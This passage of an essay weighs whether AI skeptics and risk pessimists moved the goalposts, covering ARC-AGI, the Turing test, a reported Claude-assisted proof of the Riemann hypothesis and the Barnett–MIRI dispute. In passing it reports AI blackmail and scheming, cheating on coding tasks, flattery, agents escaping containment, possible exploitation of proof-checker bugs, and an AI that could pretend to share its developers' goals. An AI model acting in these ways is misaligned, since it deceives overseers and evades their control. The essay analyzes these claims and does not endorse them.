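One reader who discussed GPT-4's answers defended changing the test each time. Nobody has an exact description of human flexibility, so the only way to check a claim that a machine has it is to keep looking for important things the machine can't do. As long as people keep finding them, "not yet" is a reasonable verdict, whatever the critics pointed to last year. I find it hard to fault this as an answer to someone announcing AGI, but it doesn't help a critic who said the approach itself couldn't get any further.

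In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, and said that even if it did, this would not show that AGI was near. He made the second claim in advance, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. But it also means that the successes he doubted would not count against his broader view.

### An octopus, a table and a five-minute chat

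Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more principled argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they refer to, and eventually impersonates one of the two. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, it can't help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and what speakers intend by them. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, and its replies were useless.

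Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the practical half of Bender and Koller's argument, that the octopus would be found out in an emergency, has fared badly. Their definition of meaning is unaffected, because no reply to a message could refute it. It is disputable whether the argument even applies to later systems. Bender and Koller limited their claim to training on form alone and said that other kinds of data might supply what was missing, and developers have since trained chatbots on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers. A defender who uses that exemption today is not moving the goalposts, since it was in the original paper, but it now covers nearly every system in use.

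In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a specific prediction about models trained on text. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, ordinary chatbots correctly answered that the object would move.

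LeCun's table example failed by its own standard, at least as far as anyone can tell from a written answer. He could reply that a model may produce the right sentence without understanding tables, but then the table was a poor example to choose. He still holds the wider theory that machines need to learn from something richer than text, and he left Meta to start a company based on it, so it is hard to doubt his sincerity.

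Critics objected to the Turing test long before a language model was reported to have passed it. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with each questioner chatting to a person and a machine at once. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, questioners took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Without the persona the figure was 36 percent, and for the old chatbot ELIZA it was 23 percent.

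Few people announced that machines could now think when language models were reported to pass the Turing test in 2025. Prominent objections to the test long predate that result, which weakens the charge that skeptics moved the goalposts. John Searle published his argument that a program could pass without understanding anything in 1980, and Ned Block published another argument against the test in 1981. Gary Marcus dismissed it in the New Yorker in 2014 and suggested asking machines to watch an unfamiliar video and answer questions about it. None of the three had said that a pass would impress them. Someone who had said so and then dismissed the 2025 result would have moved the goalposts, but people who make the charge rarely name anyone who did.

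### Three versions of ARC

François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to avoid this sort of argument. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In the 2019 paper that introduced them, Chollet wrote that a machine that solved them at human level could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally take humanlike fluid intelligence. He also listed the puzzles' weaknesses, including the possibility that someone would find a shortcut.

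Language models made little progress on the ARC-AGI benchmark for years. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7 percent within the contest's spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. He called this "a surprising and important step-function increase" and said that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI could do.

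On the same day, Chollet wrote that passing ARC did not amount to achieving AGI and that he didn't think o3 was AGI. He said he had repeated the warning dozens of times that year. His position may look like a retreat from the 2019 paper, because a machine with humanlike fluid intelligence would be most of the way to AGI, but if he retreated, he did so before o3. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher with good reason to contradict him, backed him up. Brown remarked that people have a long history of holding up a benchmark as proof of superintelligence and then feeling underwhelmed by whatever beats it. According to *o3 oh my*, a roundup of reactions, he added that Chollet and his partner Mike Knoop had always been clear that beating ARC wouldn't imply AGI.

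Chollet had already begun work on a second version, partly because the first had proved vulnerable to the shortcut he feared. The combined entries to a 2020 contest had solved nearly half of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. Marcus, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, quoted Chollet as expecting that o3 might score under 30 percent on the new version, while a smart person would score over 95 percent. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 had scored 3 percent.

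By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so players have to explore to find the goal. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while the best models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

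Chollet does well on the five questions. He put his reasons on record before the results, and each version of his benchmark produced a result that could have gone the other way. He also gave a stopping point, writing in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This standard has no date and depends on how hard someone looks for such tasks, but AI could meet it. AI systems have also been taking less time to nearly beat each new version, which is evidence about AI and not only about the puzzles.

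### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number $x$, about one integer in $\ln x$ is prime, so a natural estimate for the number of primes up to $n$ is

$$\int_2^n \frac{dx}{\ln x}$$

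If the hypothesis is true, the real count never differs from this estimate by much more than $\sqrt{n}$, about what one would expect if the primes were chosen at random.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several different proof-checking programs by the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which he described as an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026). That version was more than 250,000 pages long.

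Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a much more credible proxy test for AI than playing chess. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI able to prove it, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

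Marcus (2026) responded within two days in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then gave several reasons, of varying age and quality, not to conclude much from it.

Marcus stressed that Claude had not worked alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided it for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, no current AI could have produced the proof unaided. He argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. Marcus had set this standard before the result, in a bet with Miles Brundage that required "little or no human involvement" in discoveries. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's own account, part of which fits Marcus's description. Alpöge says that he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found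 the right setting for them. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made dozens of suggestions like one he describes as enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Marcus tells his readers almost nothing about this part of the account, though he writes a good deal about Alpöge's role.

He next discussed Lean and its library, mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. A mathematical system can check with certainty whether it has made a mistake, so success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can check answers that way. He wrote that verifiable methods had helped mathematics more than other fields, "exactly as I predicted in 2024."

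The record mostly supports Marcus. In July 2024 he used Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, another system that works with Lean, to argue for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. The day after the o3 demonstration that December, he observed that nearly everything OpenAI had shown was mathematics, coding or puzzles, where developers can generate practice problems in bulk. He had seen no evidence that o3 would be reliable in open-ended domains. In October 2026, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the new system might be a step toward AGI or might be a clever use of Lean in "a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". He therefore held this standard before the Riemann proof and did not invent it in November as an excuse.

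Marcus was more selective about the rest of 2024. His July 2024 essay, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, opened with the forecast that generative AI would "soon flame out". In September, according to Häggström, he chastised an OpenAI employee for misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. The rebuke wasn't a forecast, and he may have meant only the models of that month. Still, he should have mentioned it in November 2026, when he told readers what he had got right in 2024 about AI and mathematics, because he had rebuked someone for raising this very problem.

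The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of the essay. Marcus wrote that the proof reminded him of 1997, when an astonishing display of "brute force" turned out to have few uses outside chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and holds conversations, and its human partner on the proof describes it contributing ideas. A proof of 250,000 pages does suggest inelegance. But people are arguing about whether the ability generalizes, and the comparison assumes that it doesn't. Häggström expects it to generalize to AI research, and notes that software engineering and cybersecurity have advanced just as dramatically. Marcus could answer that programs, like proofs, are easy to test. Progress in a field where checking is slow and disputed would show which of them is right, but Marcus didn't name such a field or a year.

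He ended with a financial argument, saying that the result had hardly moved Anthropic's share price and that AI was still neither trustworthy enough for many uses nor profitable enough to justify the investment. He had also raised the issue of cost in 2024, but it is a separate issue from whether AI can reason.

Others argued that if AI had solved the problem sooner than expected, the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström calls this "cope". It is partly right, as the arithmetic of the undecided skeptic showed, but it can't be the whole explanation for someone who a month earlier regarded this as the hardest famous problem in mathematics. Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, accepted the premise and replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might be too.

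### A proof that nobody understands

A different group of critics asked whether Alpöge and Claude had given mathematicians what they wanted. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that a proof lets you, in principle, check a theorem yourself instead of trusting a colleague who says it is true. For that, they argue, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians have long treated a fully formal proof, with every inference spelled out, as the ideal that ordinary proofs approximate. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to choose a new ideal.

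That is an open proposal to change a standard, made after an unwelcome result, but Silvia De Toffoli had already built her account of mathematical justification around shareable arguments in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021). The dispute is much older. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match, using more than a thousand hours of computer case-checking that no person could repeat by hand. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who didn't doubt the theorem, argued that accepting this meant changing the concept of proof, because nobody could survey the whole argument. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

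So the demand for understanding passes the fourth question by more than thirty years. It also has very little to do with capability. Had he lived, Thurston could have read 17 million lines of Lean and agreed that a machine had found a proof, while still wanting a better one. The critics go wrong only when they move from "this isn't the kind of proof we value" to "AI hasn't really done it". The scare quotes in the title of De Toffoli and Duede's article encourage that move, as does the word "empty". For a reader trying to judge what AI can do, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understands is, if anything, more unsettling than one that mathematicians could follow.

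The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mixes the two complaints. The association objected that AI companies had put technical validity above clarity and understanding, and that no human could claim responsibility for the document. It added that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. This is literally true, but it is also true of most published mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede themselves describe ordinary proofs as full of gaps and, fairly often, small mistakes.

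Lean's recent record is better than that. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and had to withdraw three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). On the day of the Riemann announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, but that so far no result with one had. He acknowledged that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs, but he saw no sign of that in the Riemann case.

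The association devotes most of its statement to power, and demands democratic oversight of companies whose "uncontrolled growth" it fears. People who thought the technology was weak would have little reason to write that, so it would be a mistake to count the association among the capability skeptics who moved the goalposts.

Some people denied the result. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a supposed debunking of the proof and the many people who spread it. Several independent proof checkers contradicted the debunking. Denial is cruder than a goalpost shift and easier for an outsider to deal with, because the people denying a result keep the old standard and claim only that nobody has met it.

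### Aaronson's charge

The angriest accusation against skeptics came two months before the Riemann proof, from Aaronson (2026), who counted himself among them. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in a version that allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Humans had contributed important ideas, and people quarreled bitterly over credit. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson recalled what he and his most conservative colleagues would have said twenty years earlier. They would have said that the time to panic about AI taking over the world would be when warning signs appeared, with AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AIs solving major open problems in mathematics.

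Now that both had happened, Aaronson wrote, he recoiled from a "neverending shell game". In his description, the skeptic says that of course AI can do the latest thing and that no one ever denied it, although the skeptic himself did. The skeptic then promises to rethink everything when AI does some further thing, but doesn't when that happens. Aaronson's own rule was to ask whether, if he had heard the news twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the start of an AI takeoff. He would have, so he had to accept it now.

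This is Colin Howson's remedy for old evidence in plainer language, and it has the same weakness. Aaronson doesn't quote anything he wrote in 2006. He reconstructs what "many of us would say", and he names no skeptic who said it then and is playing the shell game today. As an accusation, it fails the first two questions. It also runs into the problem of the vanishing commentators, because the colleagues who would have panicked at a solution to Navier–Stokes may be panicking in private now, and the people writing columns may be different people.

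The charge of moving the goalposts fits Marcus only in part. He scolded someone for talking about AI and the Riemann hypothesis, and later left that out. But he never claimed that everyone had seen the proof coming, and he had given his main reason for discounting it two years before. The last part of the charge does apply, because he doesn't say in his November essay what result would make him reconsider. That is odd, since he complained in December 2024 that others wouldn't draw "lines in the sand in advance".

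Aaronson's essay is a more convincing confession. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known risk pessimist, had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes, that he had been wrong, and that he would keep asking himself why. Hofstadter had made a similar admission in 2023. A year earlier, he had published examples in the Economist of GPT-3 confidently answering nonsense questions, such as when somebody had carried the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, and had called the model clueless about its own cluelessness. After seeing its successors, he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found it traumatic. He could truthfully have said that he had only been talking about GPT-3, as Dreyfus had said about the programs of 1965.

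## The public record of risk pessimists

Eliezer Yudkowsky's central prediction has not come due. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put it in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, which nobody has built yet. Lawfare summarizes their reasoning with an analogy from the book. Evolution favored people who survived and had children, but people ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Companies may likewise select for helpful, honest AI systems but get machines with strange goals that lead to dangerous behavior in new circumstances.

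Outsiders can check only what this theory implies about weaker machines, and people disagree about whether it implies anything about them. Yudkowsky has argued that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. His defenders give the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is $2^{-60}$, less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, you can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves.

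Critics answer that an astronomer who knows an asteroid will hit the earth can also say where it will be next month. Their argument is the stronger one, because knowledge of the atom also allows short-term predictions. If its half-life is one minute, it has an even chance of decaying in the first minute and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting ten. A sensible observer who saw it last that long would start to suspect that the half-life was wrong. Similarly, a pessimist doesn't have to predict next year's products, but should be able to say how surprising a given number of uneventful years would be.

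### What Barnett said about MIRI

In 2023, some months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the model should have made MIRI's leading figures somewhat more hopeful. People often misread him as saying that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, though he urged readers not to. Everyone agreed that Yudkowsky had always expected a superintelligence to understand people very well.

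Barnett wrote about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns how good or bad it is, in a form that people can inspect and use. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie when asked, or say nothing. Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had repeatedly called the problem hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it. GPT-4's judgments about whether an outcome is good are generally about as reasonable as an ordinary person's, and it tends to do what you meant rather than what you literally said. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone, or that his argument made it easier to build an AI that does.

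Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right values into an AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions helps with that only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

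Rob Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI for ten years, asked how anyone would use a machine's skill with language to make a superintelligence safe. One defender of MIRI pointed out that a very short program could already phone a random person and ask what is good, and that people have always had access to human moral judgment without it solving the problem. Barnett's supporters thought this comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks the context for a decision, whereas engineers could build a language model into the AI making the decision.

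The pessimists also argued that caring is harder to instill than knowledge. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, so training corrects the beliefs. But an AI that secretly wants to calculate digits of pi can be an excellent chemist, and if it realizes that its developers want it to care about people, it may act as if it does. Its results would then not reveal what it really wants. A critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalize bad conduct just as they penalize wrong answers.

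Barnett and MIRI could both be partly right. Suppose a good outcome requires both a usable description of human values and an AI that cares about it. Someone who gave the first a probability of 0.3 and the second, independently, 0.1 would expect success with probability 0.03. If they raise the first number to 0.9 after seeing GPT-4, the chance of success triples to 0.09, but the chance of failure falls only from 0.97 to 0.91. Barnett would be right that they should update, though they could still correctly call the outlook terrible. If they had put the first number at 0.9 all along, GPT-4 would give them no reason to update. The dispute is therefore about how hard MIRI's writers thought the first requirement was before they saw GPT-4.

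Soares offered a prediction of his own. He recalled that in late 2021 or early 2022, people from OpenAI, "or maybe anthropic?", proposed testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He told them that such questions would be no harder for the models than any others, and he was right. But this is his memory of a private conversation, and one reader pointed out that it took place after GPT-3 came out in 2020. Barnett was asking about opinions from 2007 onward, and Soares could have changed his by 2021.

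### The texts from 2007 to 2017

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes too literally. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, you wish for her to be far from its center, and the device hurls her out. You also wanted her alive and unburned, but you didn't say so. Yudkowsky wrote that a message describing every judgment you would make about such outcomes could be finite, but not necessarily small. This sounds like Barnett's account of MIRI's position, in which the difficulty is writing everything down. But the passage doesn't imply that a machine couldn't learn the message from examples.

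After the dispute, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay denying that its example was literally about AI. One longtime reader found the denial implausible. The note is clearly marked as a later addition, but readers can't determine from it what he had in mind in 2007.

Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication" seems to support Barnett's case more. He meant the problem of conveying to a machine the boundaries of categories like "good". But he added that no training data could fully settle those boundaries, because people haven't imagined most of the cases that a superintelligent future would raise and would have to argue them out. GPT-4 can give the answer an ordinary person would give in a familiar case, which is a much lower standard. One reader suggested that one side used "human values" to mean the answers people give now, and the other used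 it to mean the answers they would reach after far more thought.

Barnett replied to this too. Yudkowsky had advised starting with an AI that performs limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Such an AI needs only enough human values to avoid dreadful side effects. Yudkowsky wrote that adequately describing such a task to the AI might be simpler than describing everything people value, but that it was "still difficult". Barnett took this as evidence that, at least as late as 2015, MIRI thought that describing even limited tasks was hard. The passage supports Barnett, though Yudkowsky doesn't specify in it how good an adequate description would have to be.

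Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) gave the pessimists the slogan they used against Barnett ten years later. In the essay, programmers write a flawed goal into a young AI, which grows intelligent enough to see that they meant something else but pursues the flawed goal anyway. Bensinger wrote that the programmers can't just tell it to adopt better values once it understands them, because "that sentence has to actually be coded in to the AI". Barnett observed that this genie does care about the goal it was given and is indifferent only to what its makers intended. By 2023 the pessimists were using the same words for a different failure, in which the developers describe the right goal and the AI acquires another one. In both failures the AI knows what its developers want but doesn't care, so the slogan fits both, and a reader could easily miss the change.

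Soares wrote two of the other texts. In a 2016 paper on how machines might learn values, he wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for the machine to learn values and making sure it would actually pursue them.

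MIRI's technical agenda from the same year is the pessimists' best document. In it, MIRI warned that a system smart enough to figure out its intended goals will not necessarily pursue them, just as people know what evolution "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. MIRI also thought that a machine might learn human intentions in much the same way that a system can learn to recognize cats in pictures, even though nobody can write a rule for that by hand.

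These texts give an outsider plenty of dated statements, though Barnett cautioned that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger each have their own views. The pessimists had distinguished between knowing and caring in writing at least six years before GPT-4, and by Yudkowsky's account much earlier than that. But they hadn't said how good a description of human values would need to be, so nobody can show that GPT-4 met their terms.

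However, the old texts present two difficulties, and in 2023 the pessimists talked as if only one had ever mattered. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, not into its predictions. That account omits the step in between, where people turn what a machine knows into a description they can use. Soares's sentence from 2016 is about that step. The pessimists could have said that one of the two problems now looked easier and that the remaining one was enough to kill everyone. This would have weakened their case very little, as the arithmetic above shows.

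They did make two smaller concessions. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues wrote that the two of them hadn't predicted AI would become so good at language before it could match humans in general science, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI". Bensinger said that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to acquire the goal its developers train it to have.

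It is hard to say what would show a pessimist that an AI does care. One critic asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them, and what they would expect to see if it did share them. One useful answer came from a reader on MIRI's side, who said he would change his mind somewhat if developers could make language models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters. Barnett also risked being wrong when he forecast that AI systems in the near future wouldn't fail dramatically on tasks like filling the cauldron. Pessimists cite the agents that escaped containment in 2026 against the optimists. Those escapes bear on Barnett's forecast, but he set no date and didn't define "dramatically".

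### Does a friendly chatbot count for anything?

Two years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a broader charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to theology than to science. The three run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop building more capable AI. An outsider should know this, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent decades on the opposite view and would also find it painful to give up.

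Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, and failed to predict that AI this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. They say that when such evidence appeared, the two "consistently argued that their theories were always compatible" with it. The critics don't decide whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always made vague ones, and say the result is the same. But the difference matters for judging honesty, since only someone who reinterprets a claim after a miss has moved the goalposts. The critics don't show reinterpretation, which would require quoting an earlier statement and a later one that conflicts with it. They have a better case for vagueness. The book says that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly not aligned with ours, which doesn't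 rule out much about AI before then.

Yudkowsky and Soares discount chatbots' friendliness as evidence of good goals because companies repeatedly train them to say friendly things. If that training would produce a friendly manner whether or not the machine has good goals, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the manner is only weak evidence about its goals. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many possible goals could lead him to share food, including generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the possibility of poisoning seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

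The coworker who brings cookies is a poor comparison, because nobody has spent months adjusting his brain until he brought them, and we know from long experience that very few people poison their colleagues. The book's point about training would apply to a job applicant who has memorized the interview answers. But the critics are right that weak evidence of good goals isn't evidence of bad ones. If an AI's friendliness isn't evidence either way, readers should keep whatever view they held before, and the pessimists need other grounds for confidence.

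The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of bad behavior by AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The list also includes cheating on programming tasks, flattery, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases are what one would expect if AI had alien drives, and that they conflict sharply with the view that AI is easy to make nice.

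They can consistently discount good behavior and count bad behavior, but doing so commits them to more than they may like. Suppose that if AI has alien drives, the chance of seeing at least one serious case in a year is 0.95, and that if AI is easy to make nice, the chance is still 0.6 because companies make mistakes. A year with a case then favors alien drives by a ratio of only about 1.6. For a year without one,

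$$\frac{P(\text{clean year} \mid \text{alien drives})}{P(\text{clean year} \mid \text{easy to make nice})} = \frac{0.05}{0.40} = 0.125$$

which is eight to one against. The more confidently a pessimist says that his theory predicted the bad cases, the more heavily a clean year would have to count against it. One friendly conversation means almost nothing, but if such cases disappeared as AI spread to more people and harder work, he couldn't wave this away.

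Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is human rather than alien, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail, flatter and cheat. They also discount the strange things chatbots do when given bizarre prompts designed to break them, because a future superintelligence need not face such prompts. But their "human drives" theory has the same fault they complain of. People have done nearly every bad thing we can describe, so nearly any misconduct by a machine trained on human writing will resemble something a person once did. If odd behavior under odd prompts doesn't count either, it is hard to see what behavior they would accept as alien.

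The two sides also disagree about whether early problems will give useful warning. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but that the ideas must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues think there will be a long stretch in between, when AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect people to notice problems and fix them during this stage. They say this has already happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5, with models becoming far more controllable because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI instead to dragons that people raise as slaves. However slowly the dragons grow, they will one day be big enough to join together and kill their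 owners.

The critics' position is easier to test than Yudkowsky and Soares's. If Barnett and colleagues are right, people should be able to see problems in each generation of AI and correct them before the next. Serious problems that persisted despite repeated attempts to fix them would count against this view. A steady run of successful fixes should count somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares, unless they say that dangerous AI would look exactly the same until the last day. In that case, this year's misbehavior can't support their view either.

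In an earlier argument over the same charge, one reader observed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues seem to have grown more confident over the years. If evidence caused this, then different evidence would have made them less confident, so the theory was falsifiable all along. The reader was puzzled that MIRI's sympathizers usually denied this.

Yudkowsky has described one such change. In the 2023 dispute, he wrote that the arrival of AI through deep learning was a huge update against humanity's chances, because nobody can see clearly how such systems work. He counted the prominence of language models as a small update in the other direction, since people might find a way to keep readable English sentences at the center of a machine's thinking. So he does not treat every surprise as bad news. Others can also check his reason, because the opacity of these systems does not depend on whether he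 likes the result. By the same reasoning, he should have become more hopeful if AI had come from a more transparent method.

### The canary

The pessimists had a good claim to vindication in November 2026. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote that for three decades people had singled out this result as the "obvious coal mine canary" that would warn of dangerous AI. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which can't be used to build a bomb, though the same process may soon produce something that can. He expected the methods behind the proof to work on anything people can test, including better ways of building AI.

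He also explained why this case differed from earlier ones. When AI solved some other famous problem, a skeptic could suspect that it had solved only the problems that happened to be easy for machines. That suspicion doesn't apply to a problem that people chose beforehand. This is Popper's reasoning about risky predictions, and it is sound if people did choose the problem beforehand.

*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a post in which, Snider says, Yudkowsky named an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. The post's serial number dates it to December 22, 2024, two days after OpenAI announced o3. Andrew Sutherland, who isn't a professional pessimist, said the same year that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could solve it.

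The Riemann hypothesis also appears in much older writing about dangerous AI, but in a different role. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario in which people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing everyone. The entry tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky and refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, an early work by Yudkowsky. Williams notes that Nick Bostrom used the same story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The danger in this story comes from a badly chosen goal, whether or not the AI ever finds a proof, so the story doesn't present a proof as a warning sign.

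If anything, the old story about an AI that consumes the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis makes November's news look slightly better. Somebody did ask an AI for that proof, and it produced 17 million lines of Lean and did no such damage. Pessimists will say, correctly, that Claude had no power to do otherwise and that the story was always about a much stronger machine.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and risk pessimist, planned to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander, which he remembered as another early mention of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of powerful AI. When he checked, he found that Alexander had written about a different famous problem, P versus NP, and he said so in his post. If he had relied on his memory, he would have credited the pessimists with a prediction that nobody made. Yudkowsky's "three decades" may be a similar slip, since he had been reading about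 AI and the Riemann hypothesis for most of that time.

Häggström's own record is better documented. In September 2025, at a seminar the organizers filmed, someone asked him whether a human or an AI would solve the problem. He recounts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026) that he said he would put his money on AI, but had no crystal ball. He was right that AI would solve it, but he didn't predict when, or what it would mean for humanity's survival. In the same post he complains that, within a week of the proof, a fellow researcher told him AI can't be creative because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He may be right, but he doesn't report what the researcher demanded of AI before the proof.

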